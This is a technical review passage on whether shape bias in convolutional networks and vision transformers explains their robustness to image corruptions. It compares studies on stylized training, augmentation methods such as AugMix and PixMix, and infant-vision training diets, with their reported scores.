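One study concludes that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mostly on local shape. The pattern was similar across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% of which depended more on local shape than on texture. None of the networks in the main comparison had trained on stylized images, so the study doesn't directly show what such training changes.

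The tests removed more local shape than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter simply because the shuffle removes more.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each picture by a fixed set of simple features, such as how much fine and coarse detail each region contains, without using the networks under test. They then compute $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. If the categories form tight, well-separated groups, $J$ is high. The damage from an alteration is

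$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If blurring lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, for instance, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the picture and shape by bending it smoothly, which leaves no seams. They then compared accuracy at levels of blur and bending that had similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from bending, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

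This isn't decisive either. Blur damages contours as well as texture, and in Jiang and colleagues' check it lowered one of the two shape measures to 57% of its original value. Their damage scale, the SDI, is also open to doubt. They fitted it to 800 clean photographs using up to 512 dimensions, which makes it easy to separate those photographs almost perfectly. The SDI may then rise because a picture no longer closely matches its original, even if the category is still obvious.

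Suppression tests also have a drawback for explaining robustness. They estimate reliance on a cue from the accuracy a network loses when the picture is degraded, and some of the degradations closely resemble those in ImageNet-C. Any network that stays accurate on blurred pictures will appear to rely little on texture, whatever the reason for its accuracy. Explaining that accuracy by the network's low reliance on texture would then be circular.

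### What each explanation loses if the scores are invalid

If the tests don't measure reliance on shape, the shape explanation loses the most support. Its first step is that stylized training makes networks rely on shape, and the main evidence is the rise in ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. If that rise mostly reflects resistance to style transfer, this step has little support. Work by Wen and colleagues and by Doshi and colleagues suggests that the step is false for global shape. Revising the claim to say that networks learn to use local shape, such as the contour of an eye, would weaken the original argument, which was that an object's outline stays visible when noise hides its fur. A small contour is easier to hide than an outline. The revised claim would also be hard to distinguish from the augmentation account, in which networks learn whatever features survive a change of style.

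If the shape scores were invalid, some of the evidence against the shape explanation would also be lost. The edge network's many shape answers would no longer show that it relies on shape in the relevant sense, so its poor robustness would count less against the explanation. The same is true of the stylized network with a shape bias of 81% and an ordinary mCE. Wen and colleagues' test partly replaces that second piece of evidence. In their test, the stylized network was 17 points worse than the ordinary one at detecting global structure, yet its average accuracy on corrupted images was practically the same.

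The best positive evidence for the augmentation account is that adding styles to edge maps raised mCA by almost ten points, a result that would stand even if the tests don't measure reliance on shape. But in that case, proponents of the account would have to drop the claim that increased reliance on shape is only a byproduct, since that requires knowing whether reliance on shape increased at all.

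The comparison between shape labels and texture labels on the same stylized images would still support the two-cue explanation, because it also used no shape score. But the two cues are hard to define. A lemon's "texture" includes its colour and, after style transfer, perhaps pieces of its outline. The shuffled squares of Qiu and colleagues also contain parts of objects. A network that benefits from both labels may be combining large and small pieces of shape, or shape and colour, while making little use of texture in the sense of a repeating surface pattern.

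## Whether shape bias gained in other ways brings robustness

If relying on shape makes networks robust, any method that increases this reliance should help, even without style transfer. Training on edge maps made networks classify by shape more often but did not make them more robust. However, edge maps look so unlike photographs that training on them may have hidden a benefit of relying on shape. Other researchers have tried less drastic methods.

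A fair test needs a shape score and a corruption score from the same network, and clean accuracy close to the baseline's. The method also shouldn't expose the network to degraded images, because the augmentation account would then explain any gain equally well. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, but three report both scores for the same networks: one on transformers, one on edge overlays and one on training that imitates infant vision.

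### Transformers trained only on stylized images

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) trained two transformers on Stylized-ImageNet alone. DeiT-S, which is about the size of a ResNet-50, reached a shape bias of 93%, close to the human figure of 95.9%. The smaller DeiT-T reached 87%. Ordinary transformers recognise shuffled pictures better than convolutional networks do, but the two trained on stylized images lost much of that advantage, which suggests that they had come to depend more on how the parts of a picture are arranged.

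| Network | Training images | Augmentation | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Photographs | Yes | 54.6 |
| DeiT-T | Photographs | Yes | 71.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | No | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized | No | 77.3 |
| DeiT-S | Stylized | No | 84.0 |
| DeiT-T | Stylized | No | 94.4 |

Naseer and colleagues conclude that training for a higher shape bias makes both convolutional networks and transformers more vulnerable to common corruptions. The difference is only 0.6 points for the ResNet-50 and 23 to 29 points for the transformers, but the stylized transformers were also trained without the usual augmentation, Mixup or label smoothing, which softens the target labels slightly. Naseer and colleagues left these out because further alterations distorted the shapes in stylized images and made training unstable.

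Transformers normally train with heavy augmentation, so training without it could explain much of the damage. A DeiT-S trained on photographs without augmentation would show how much, but the comparison doesn't include one. Naseer and colleagues take the table as a sign that augmentation improves robustness.

Clean accuracy also differed widely between the models. The stylized DeiT-S classified only 52.5% of clean photographs correctly, and the stylized DeiT-T 40.5%. AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C is about 79%, so the ordinary DeiT-S's mCE of 54.6 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 57%. The ordinary DeiT-S is therefore more accurate on corrupted photographs than the stylized one is on clean photographs. By the same conversion, the stylized DeiT-S classifies about 34% of corrupted photographs correctly. That is about 64% of its clean accuracy, almost the same share as the stylized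 ResNet-50 keeps, so its high mCE mostly reflects poor accuracy on photographs in general.

The result shows that a shape bias close to a person's is not enough for a good corruption score. It is much weaker evidence about whether relying on shape does harm, or whether it would help a network that had trained properly.

Another experiment in the same study could have given a clearer answer, but the table of corruption scores doesn't include its networks. Naseer and colleagues built transformers with two outputs, one trained in the ordinary way and the other to imitate a ResNet-50 that had learned from stylized images. In the DeiT-S, the ordinary output had a shape bias of 39% and the imitating output 47%. Both outputs draw on the same network, so comparing them on ImageNet-C would have held most of the training fixed. Their accuracies on clean images were also closer, at 75.3% and 67.7%.

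### Suppressing texture inside the network

A network can also learn to ignore texture without any change to its training pictures. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, start from the observation that texture repeats itself. A patch of fur looks like the patches around it, but the tip of an ear does not. They measure how surprising a patch is given its neighbours, which they call its self-information $\mathcal{I}$. During training, they randomly set some of the network's early responses to zero, choosing the response to a patch with a probability that falls as its information rises:

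$$r\propto e^{-\mathcal{I}/T}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the method favors dropping patches with little information. If a patch of fur has 0.3 less information than a patch with an ear tip, the method drops the fur about 2.7 times as often at $T=0.3$ and about 22,000 times as often at $T=0.03$. A very high temperature gives ordinary dropout, which ignores content. At the end, Shi and colleagues switch the method off and train briefly on ordinary pictures, so the finished network has to ignore texture by itself.

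They measured reliance on shape by cutting photographs into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffling the patches. An ordinary network kept 93.0% of its accuracy, and one trained with informative dropout kept 79.9%. They tested corruptions on Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs, where the two networks had almost identical clean accuracy (82.98% and 83.14%). Informative dropout raised accuracy by three to four points on each type of noise, by 3.3 on snow and by 2.7 on frost.

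Informative dropout improved accuracy on 12 of the 18 corruptions Shi and colleagues tested, which they describe as a consistent improvement across most corruptions. But accuracy fell on all four kinds of blur, by up to 4.4 points, and also on reduced contrast and elastic distortion. Average accuracy over the 18 rose only from 70.6% to 71.0%. Adding informative dropout to adversarial training lowered the average by 0.1 points. These results are probably for mild corruption. Shi and colleagues list the severity as the lowest in the main table and the highest in the appendix, but the accuracies are too close to those on clean pictures for the highest to be plausible.

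The shape score and the corruption scores also come from different networks. For the shuffling test, Shi and colleagues trained a network on a small set of photographs in seven classes, with $T=0.03$. For the corruption test, they used $T=0.3$, which made the dropping much less selective, and they dropped about half as many responses, in fewer layers. The second network may therefore not have relied on shape to the same extent.

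Informative dropout varies what the later layers receive, because each pass removes different parts of the features, though it doesn't blur or repaint the pictures. That variation could make a network tolerate noise even if the parts removed had nothing to do with texture. Ordinary dropout would be the right control. Shi and colleagues didn't run it on corrupted pictures, but they did run it in a test of learning new bird species from a few examples. There it improved accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for informative dropout at its best setting.

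Li, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a simpler intervention in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*. They keep only the strongest responses in each feature map, such as the top 10% or 20%, and set the rest to zero. Doing this to a pretrained AlexNet or VGG-16, with no further training, raised shape bias to about the level of the best transformers in their comparison. They use "robustness" to mean resistance to misleading textures, not to noise or blur. Still, the method would suit a test of the shape explanation very well, because it changes a network's shape bias without changing its weights or training images. One would only need to run the network on ImageNet-C with and without the change. If the version with the higher shape bias did better, varied training data could not be the reason.

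### Edges laid over scrambled photographs

Tripathi reports much larger gains. The method takes an edge map of one photograph and lays it over a second photograph whose patches have been shuffled. The combined picture carries the label of the edge map:

$$I_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,I_{\text{shuffled}}+(1-\lambda)\,I_{\text{edges}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ varies at random from picture to picture and averages 0.8. A typical training picture is therefore a faint drawing of, say, a teapot over a strong jumble of pieces from a street scene. The network has to find the teapot's lines among the edges from the street. Each training batch is half such pictures and half ordinary photographs.

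The next table compares this method with the two-label training of Li, Yu and colleagues, which applies the texture of one photograph to another. Each cell shows shape bias, then mCE.

| Network | Ordinary training | Two-label training | Edge overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.8% / 75.0 | 23.1% / 67.5 | 23.5% / 58.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.4% / 69.8 | 27.7% / 62.2 | 26.0% / 53.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% / 67.2 | 28.8% / 58.9 | 27.9% / 53.0 |
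| ViT-S (a transformer) | 33.3% / 55.1 | 36.6% / 42.2 | 34.6% / 41.5 |

Both scores improve in every row. Edge overlays raise clean accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points for the ResNets but by six points for the ViT-S, so part of the ViT-S's lower mCE may come from better classification overall.

The sizes of the changes are a problem for the claim that shape bias causes robustness, because a small rise in shape bias came with a large benefit and a much larger rise came with none. On the ResNet-50, shape bias rose by less than four points while mCE fell by 16.5. Training on stylized images alone raised the same architecture's shape bias by nearly 60 points and left its mCE about the same. On three of the four networks, two-label training produces a higher shape bias than edge overlays but also a higher mCE, which is further evidence against the claim.

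Tripathi responds that the cue-conflict test favours networks trained on style transfer. The paper prefers to measure the share of a network's internal features that respond to shape, found by comparing the features for pairs of pictures that show the same shape. Edge overlays score higher than two-label training on this measure for all four networks (22.2% against 20.4% on the ResNet-101, for example), which matches how the two methods rank by mCE. This fits the shape explanation better, though the differences are at most about two percentage points. The measure also fails to rank ordinary transformers by robustness. The largest, ViT-L, has a slightly smaller share of shape features than the next largest, ViT-B, but a far better mCE (33.1 against 50.8).

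The networks may also have learned something narrower than shape. The ResNet-50's accuracy on edge drawings rose from 13.8% to 35.6%, while its accuracy on silhouettes stayed at 54.4%. The ResNet-152 showed nearly the same pattern, but the ResNet-101 improved on both.

The augmentation account can easily explain these gains, since the strength of the overlay, the pairing of photographs and the order of the patches all change at random. Training a network to recognize a faint drawing under strong clutter also helps it recognize an object under noise or snow. A useful control would keep the clutter but replace the edge map with a faint copy of the whole photograph, including its texture. If that network became just as robust, the edge map would not be the cause of the gains.

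### Methods with no direct measure of shape bias

Two recent methods improved accuracy on corrupted images, but their reported results don't include a shape score, so we can't tell whether relying on shape caused the improvement. Both methods also process the image in ways that could improve accuracy even if the classifier doesn't rely more on shape.

Ranabhat and colleagues train a network's early layers to respond similarly to a picture and its blurred copy. Average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8% on blurred pictures but fell from 51.5% to 49.6% on noisy ones. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed close, falling by 0.6 points. If the shape explanation were right, accuracy on noisy pictures should have risen too, because noise is supposed to hide texture and leave outlines visible. The gain on blur and loss on noise look more like the result of practice on blurred pictures.

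ODF-Net, the network of Patel and colleagues, is harder to dismiss, because the smaller version's gain on CIFAR-10-C came with almost no change in clean accuracy (86.31% and 86.44%). It trains only on clean pictures, but its edge-detecting stream filters every picture, both in training and in use. The stream divides the edge strength in each direction by its average over the picture. Halving a picture's contrast halves both numbers, so the result stays the same. This, rather than shape, could explain some of the seven-point gain on low-contrast pictures, although accuracy on fog, which also lowers contrast, fell by 3.6 points.

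The step that repairs broken contours also blurs the signal slightly, because each position's new value combines 52% of its old value with 12% of the value at each of the four adjacent positions. If the noise at neighbouring positions were independent, one step would reduce it by about 43%. The actual reduction is smaller, because the edge filters make neighbouring noise similar and a shortcut carries the unsmoothed signal forward. A network with this stream could therefore do well on noisy pictures because it averages the noise away. Testing an ordinary network with the same smoothing but no edge filters would show how much of the gain comes from this averaging.

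In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) claim to induce shape bias, but they do not test the network on cue-conflict or corrupted images, so the study provides no evidence yet on whether shape bias brings robustness. They change the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest response in each small window, by spreading the window's sampling points apart so that it covers a wider area. They leave all the filters unchanged and retrain only the final layer. They infer a shift towards shape from accuracy on six small data sets. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on silhouettes and 1.7 on traffic signs, and fell by 0.9 on sketches, 3.7 on textures and 12.8 on dog breeds. The losses on textures and dogs are much clearer than the gains on shapes, so the network may have become worse at using texture without becoming much better at using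 shape.

### Training that imitates an infant's vision

The best evidence for the shape explanation outside stylized training comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Newborns' vision is blurred, pale and low in contrast, and it improves over years. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and degraded a network's training pictures to match. Early in training, the pictures look roughly as they would to a newborn, and later they are ordinary photographs. The test pictures are sharp unless the test itself degrades them.

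The degradation has three parts. Colour fades in from grey as the simulated age increases. Blur decreases with age. For an eye with 20/600 vision, which must stand at 20 feet to see what a normal eye sees at 600, a 224-pixel picture gets a blur about nine pixels wide (in standard deviation), and for normal vision the blur is 0.3 pixels. The third part imitates poor sensitivity to contrast. It breaks the picture down into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold that depends on the age $t$ in months:

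$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity, scaled so that an adult's is 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the initial threshold and how fast it falls. At full sensitivity, the filter deletes nothing. In the main version $\beta$ is 0.0001, so if sensitivity at birth is close to zero, the filter starts by deleting any wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power, or a hundredth of its amplitude.

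Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 34% and a clean accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the diet, which passes through the early stages fastest, raised shape bias to 70% and clean accuracy to 65.0%. A middle version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of clean accuracy. The strongest version reached a shape bias of 90%.

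They then tested 16 kinds of degradation, including noise, blur, rain, snow and JPEG compression. At high severities, the middle version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on image-quality faults such as pixelation. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images, so a better starting point can't explain these gains. In most cases, robustness rose with shape bias from the mildest version to the strongest.

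The rise in shape bias is also more believable after training on the diet than after stylized training, because a second test supports it. Lu and colleagues used pictures of scenes arranged to form the shape of an object, such as a street that forms the outline of a guitar. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on style-transferred pictures in 14.3%, and one trained on the strongest version of the diet in 36.2%.

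To find out which part of the diet mattered, they trained networks on each part separately. Contrast alone raised shape bias to 73% and blur alone to only 41%, compared with 85% for all three parts together in this experiment. Contrast, which raised shape bias the most, also improved robustness the most across most corruptions, as the shape explanation predicts. Blur and colour helped mainly with blurred and JPEG-compressed pictures and did little against noise or weather. Each network was trained only once.

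However, this method changes the training pictures more than any other in this group. The network trained on blurred pictures, so its near-human accuracy on the blur test is weak evidence about the effect of shape bias. The contrast filter may also protect against noise directly. Noise adds a little power to many waves, which swamps the weak ones but hardly affects the strong ones, so a network that learned only from strong waves should tolerate noise whether or not those waves trace an object's outline. JPEG compression also discards weak, fine patterns, much as the filter does. Rain and snow are less like anything in the training pictures, so the gains on them are harder to explain by training on similar distortions.

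The agreement between shape bias and robustness doesn't settle the matter either. The stronger versions of the diet expose the network to more degraded pictures, so the augmentation account also predicts that they will be more robust. That account could also explain the results for the separate parts, if the contrast filter is the most useful augmentation of the three.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes a similar programme for networks that learn from unlabelled videos. It imitates the development of colour vision and sharpness, and an infant's exposure to smoothly changing scenes, but not the development of contrast sensitivity. Each part improved robustness to corruptions on its own, so imitating contrast development is not the only way to improve robustness. The two studies' training methods differ too much to compare the sizes of their gains directly.

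Lu and colleagues have an answer to the augmentation account. They trained a control network on the same range of blur, contrast and colour, but in random order instead of from newborn to adult. From a simulated age of about 20 months onward, the control network had a lower shape bias than the network trained in the natural order, averaged over three runs. They conclude that the order of development gives an advantage over random augmentation. But they report this comparison only for shape bias, not for robustness, which is what the two accounts disagree about.

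Testing the two networks on corrupted pictures would distinguish between the explanations better than any result above. Both networks saw the same variety of pictures, but the one trained in the natural order relies more on shape. If shape brings robustness, that network should do better. If variety does, the shuffled network should do at least as well, and perhaps better, because it still sees degraded pictures at the end of training. Geirhos and colleagues found that their network lost much of its robustness when training finished on ordinary photographs. The natural order also finishes this way, so a clear lead for that network would be strong evidence for shape.

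## Whether networks become robust without becoming more shape-biased

If networks need shape to resist corruption, any training that makes them robust should also raise their shape bias. A network that copes well with noise and fog but has an ordinary shape bias would be a counterexample. It would undermine the argument that the broad improvement from stylized training could hardly come from anything but shape. Stylized training could still work through shape, though, since there may be several routes to robustness.

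### Robust networks that never saw a stylized image

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) alters training pictures with simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of brightness levels). It runs each picture through three random chains of one to three operations, averages the results with random weights, and then averages this mixture with the original photograph. Long chains can make a picture unrecognisable, and the averaging limits the damage. The method leaves out noise, blur and changes of contrast, colour and brightness because they overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

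They also penalise the network when its predictions for a photograph and two altered copies disagree. With $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the three sets of predicted class probabilities, this consistency loss is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\frac{p_1+p_2+p_3}{3}$$

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so the loss is zero when all three predictions agree. Most of the benefit seems to come from variety. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%.

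On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4. Training on photographs and stylized images lowered it to 73.3, and combining the two methods lowered it to 64.9. Stylization lowered mCE by 7.3 points by itself but only 3.5 when added to AugMix, which suggests the two methods teach a network some of the same things. AugMix also raised accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points, while stylization lowered it by 3.3.

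Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduce DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It distorts a picture by passing it through either a network built to compress images or one built to enlarge them, while randomly zeroing, negating or transposing parts of the network's weights and signals. The object stays recognisable, and the distortion differs from picture to picture. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix gained about 19 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C, more than other networks gained from a thousand times as much labelled data.

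They take their results as support for the view that reliance on texture makes networks fragile, and suggest that diverse augmentation reduces this reliance. But they infer the reduction from better accuracy on altered images, without a cue-conflict test, so the reduction can't also be evidence of what caused the better accuracy.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training pictures is even simpler and works surprisingly well. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it further with Gaussian noise on half the pictures. In a second method, adversarial noise training, a small network learns to generate the noise that causes the most classification errors, while the classifier learns to classify the noisy pictures correctly. One version of this generator can produce noise correlated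 across patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which looks a little like snow. The table gives accuracy on clean and corrupted photographs. The last column leaves out the three noise corruptions, on which the noise-trained networks have an obvious advantage.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | The 12 other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Photographs and stylized images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
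| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise (3×3) | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial noise (3×3) and stylized images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Networks trained with plain Gaussian noise do slightly better than networks trained on stylized images, even on blur, weather and digital distortions. This result weakens one argument for the shape explanation, which is that stylization helps against many kinds of distortion. That argument relied on a 2018 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that training on one distortion gives little protection against others. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used far stronger noise. With the right amount of noise, training does protect against other distortions.

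Stylization still adds something that noise training lacks. On the twelve other corruptions, it adds 4.3 points by itself and 3.6 on top of adversarial noise. This gain could come from reliance on shape or just from a different kind of variety in the training images. None of these three papers measures shape bias, so they show that networks can become robust without stylized images, but not that they can do so without relying more on shape.

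### Noise, blur and colour changes also raise shape bias

Hermann and colleagues measured how altering training images affects shape bias by training ResNet-50s on ImageNet with a random half of the images in each batch altered. An ordinary network had a shape bias of 19.5%. Gaussian noise raised it to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%, while quarter and half turns left it at 19.4%. Noise, blur and colour distortion together raised it to 36.1%. With less severe cropping, more frequent alterations and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

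This increase occurred both because shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all cue-conflict images and because texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

The result fits the idea that augmentation causes both shape bias and robustness. Noise hides the finest detail in an image, blur removes it, and colour distortion makes hue unreliable, so the network has to use features that survive, such as larger contours. These features often match the shape label on a cue-conflict image and stay visible in noise or fog. Rotating an image leaves its surface patterns intact, so the network can still rely on them.

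Defenders of the shape explanation can also cite the results of Rusak and colleagues as support because, on their account, training with noise is another way to make texture unreliable and so teach shape. The two sides could agree on most of the details, but they disagree about whether a network that used other features that survive image corruption, such as broad patches of light and dark, would be just as robust.

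Another pair of results shows how easily shape bias and robustness can increase together. Hermann and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised network with the image alterations used in SimCLR (random crops, colour distortion and blur). Its shape bias was 40.4%, compared with 21.9% for a standard network, and its accuracy on clean images was slightly higher. Supervised networks trained this way also performed well on noisy images in the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues. These results are consistent with either explanation.

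Random cropping is an exception, because it adds variety but lowers shape bias. Networks usually train on random crops, which may show only part of an object and so make its overall shape a less dependable cue. The ResNet-50's shape bias was 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with a fixed central crop. The effect of variety on shape bias therefore depends on which properties of the picture vary. Hermann and colleagues tested networks on sketches and stylized images but not on common corruptions, so it is unclear whether the centrally cropped network was also more robust. Its accuracy on clean images was six points lower, which would complicate the comparison.

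### Shape bias across 48 trainings of one network

Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper report the missing shape scores in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* They compared 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained, and ran every test on the same system with the same image processing. The table shows some of these networks and their accuracy averaged over 19 corruptions.

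| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 41.1% | 21% |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 80.3% | 50.0% | 17% |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.4% | 51.9% | 23% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | 30% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 54.4% | 39% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 59.5% | 52% |
| Noise | 67.2% | 44.4% | 51% |

AugMix and DeepAugment both raise shape bias, and combining them raises it most and also gives the most robust network, as the shape explanation predicts. Across the twelve networks that Gavrikov and Keuper class as trained with augmentation, the rank correlation between shape bias and corrupted accuracy is about 0.6. Excluding the noise-trained network, which is much less accurate than the others on clean photographs, raises the correlation to about 0.8.

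Gavrikov and Keuper nevertheless conclude that shape bias does not explain robustness. Among networks that were not adversarially trained, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and stylized images, but not significantly with robustness. Their sample extends beyond the augmentation group to include networks trained with modern recipes, which are robust but strongly texture-biased. Their robustness score is also broader, averaging results on ImageNet-C, a second set of corruptions, and ImageNet-A, whose pictures are difficult but undamaged. Only strongly texture-biased networks improved much on ImageNet-A, so including it makes a positive correlation with shape bias less likely.

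The network trained with the modern torchvision recipe is a clearer problem for the shape explanation. Its shape bias is four points lower than the ordinary network's, but its accuracy on corrupted photographs is nine points higher. About four of those nine points match its higher accuracy on clean photographs. The rest is there because corruption lowers its accuracy by 30 points, compared with 35 for the ordinary network.

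One network outside the augmentation group is harder to reconcile with the view that augmentation, not shape bias, makes networks robust. Its convolution filters have random weights, yet it has a shape bias of 31% and an accuracy of 45.2% on corrupted photographs. That accuracy is four points higher than the ordinary network's, though its accuracy on clean photographs is slightly lower. But the network might resist noise because it can't tune its filters to fine patterns, whether or not it relies on shape.

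### A pair of networks with the numbers worked out

PixMix, which blends training pictures with patterned images such as fractals, comes closest to making a network more robust without making it more shape-biased. Corrupting the photographs lowers the ordinary network's accuracy from 76.15% to 41.12%, a loss of 35.0 points, and lowers the accuracy of the PixMix network trained for 90 passes from 77.36% to 51.87%, a loss of 25.5. PixMix therefore improves accuracy by 10.75 points on corrupted photographs but only 1.2 on clean ones. Shape bias rises by two points, from 21% to 23%.

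When Li and colleagues gave stylized images shape labels, shape bias rose by seven points and accuracy on corrupted images rose by about 6.5. At that rate, a two-point rise in shape bias would add about 1.9 points of accuracy, leaving nearly nine points of the gain unexplained.

The measured difference in shape bias is uncertain, because an ordinary ResNet-50 gives the shape or texture label on only about 60% of the 1,200 cue-conflict images. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from −2 to +6 points. Even six points would account for only about half of the gain in robustness. A second PixMix network, trained for twice as long, gives a similar result, with 53.0% accuracy on corrupted photographs and a shape bias of 26%.

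The number of shape answers could weaken this case considerably, but the published tables give only the ratio. Suppose, using invented counts, that the ordinary network gave 150 shape answers and 564 texture answers, and the PixMix network gave 210 and 703. Their shape biases would be 21% and 23%, as observed, but the PixMix network would have recognised 40% more shapes. If the real counts were similar, a defender of the shape explanation could say that PixMix had improved the network's use of both shape and texture.

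Other tests partly support that reply. The PixMix network trained for 90 passes recognises 28.6% of sketches, against 24.1% for the ordinary network, and 45.0% of stylized images, against 37.1%. It evidently recognises objects better when their normal texture is missing, even though its shape bias is hardly any higher. Firmer evidence that robustness can be separated from shape would need equal shape counts and equal scores on a test such as the visual anagrams, where suppressing texture can't help. Still, these two networks do count against the claim that networks become robust by *preferring* shape to texture, which is what shape bias measures.

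Some of PixMix's robustness may also come from fractal patterns that resemble the test corruptions. If so, PixMix would still show that robustness can improve without an increase in shape bias, but it would be less informative about stylization.

### StyleAug on a ResNet-50 and a transformer

In *How to augment your ViTs?*, Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021) compared their stylization method, StyleAug, with AugMix and with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen simple operations. Before the comparison, they removed any operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C. StyleAug uses AdaIN to give a training picture the style of another picture in the same batch, then averages the result with the original in roughly equal parts. This resembles the blending that Mummadi and colleagues used, but without edge maps. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, ViT-S, for 100 passes,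 with and without the consistency loss from AugMix.

They present the scores as bar charts, so the table compares the methods by rank.

| Network | Highest accuracy on corrupted images | Highest shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | StyleAug | StyleAug |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment and AugMix | StyleAug |

The transformer result is what the shape explanation predicts. On the ResNet-50, StyleAug again produces the highest shape bias, but RandAugment and AugMix make the network more robust. So the method that increases shape bias most isn't necessarily the one that makes a network most robust. RandAugment and AugMix probably didn't leave shape bias at its ordinary level, though, judging by the AugMix network that Gavrikov and Keuper tested.

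The consistency loss changes how a network learns from altered pictures without changing the kind of alteration, so it provides another comparison. On the transformer, it greatly increased shape bias and often raised accuracy on corrupted images by close to five points. It also raised accuracy on clean images with every augmentation, so some of the improvement may just reflect better classification. On the ResNet-50, it tended to increase shape bias too, but accuracy on corrupted images rose with some augmentations and fell with others. If a higher shape bias reliably made networks more robust, the ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images should have improved more consistently. The comparison is imperfect because Umakantha and colleagues used smaller batches with the consistency loss to make room for the three versions of each picture it needs at once.

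### Thirty-nine augmentations compared

Golpayegani and colleagues tested many more augmentations, 39 in all, by training a separate ResNet-50 with each on 100 ImageNet classes. The augmentations included changing the brightness, simulating weather, blurring, distorting and hiding parts of the picture. Each network trained for 40 passes on the original pictures and an equal number of altered ones. They then tested each network on the 17 sets of altered images from the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues. Five of these sets form a "style" group of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized pictures and cue-conflict images. The other twelve form a "noise" group, which includes blur and other digital damage.

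As shape bias rose across the networks, accuracy on the style group usually rose, but accuracy on the noise group fell. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants robust networks should aim for robustness directly rather than for shape bias.

The rise on the style group partly results from the test's design. Its cue-conflict images are the ones Golpayegani and colleagues used to measure shape bias. The correct answer on them is the shape label, so a network that gives more shape answers will tend to score higher on both measures. Sketches and silhouettes also contain little of an object's normal texture, so better accuracy on them is weak evidence of robustness to fog or noise.

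The fall on the noise group matters more for the shape explanation, but it depends on a curve that Golpayegani and colleagues fitted to scattered points. The curve is a second-degree polynomial, which can bend only once, and a few networks with unusually high shape bias could determine where it ends up. They don't report how well the curve fits or how much it would change with different training runs. The result also conflicts with the pattern among the twelve augmented networks of Gavrikov and Keuper. Several methods used to train those twelve were designed for robustness, while most of the 39 are single, simple alterations, so the two groups may differ in how much useful variety they provide.

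Rotation raised accuracy on the noise group from 42.99% to 46.27%, and Hermann and colleagues found that rotating images leaves shape bias unchanged. Together these results seem to show networks becoming more robust without becoming more shape-biased, but rotation raised clean accuracy even more, by 4.7 points. The rotated copies had doubled the training set, which could explain some of both improvements.

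### Stylized training after its shape bias has gone

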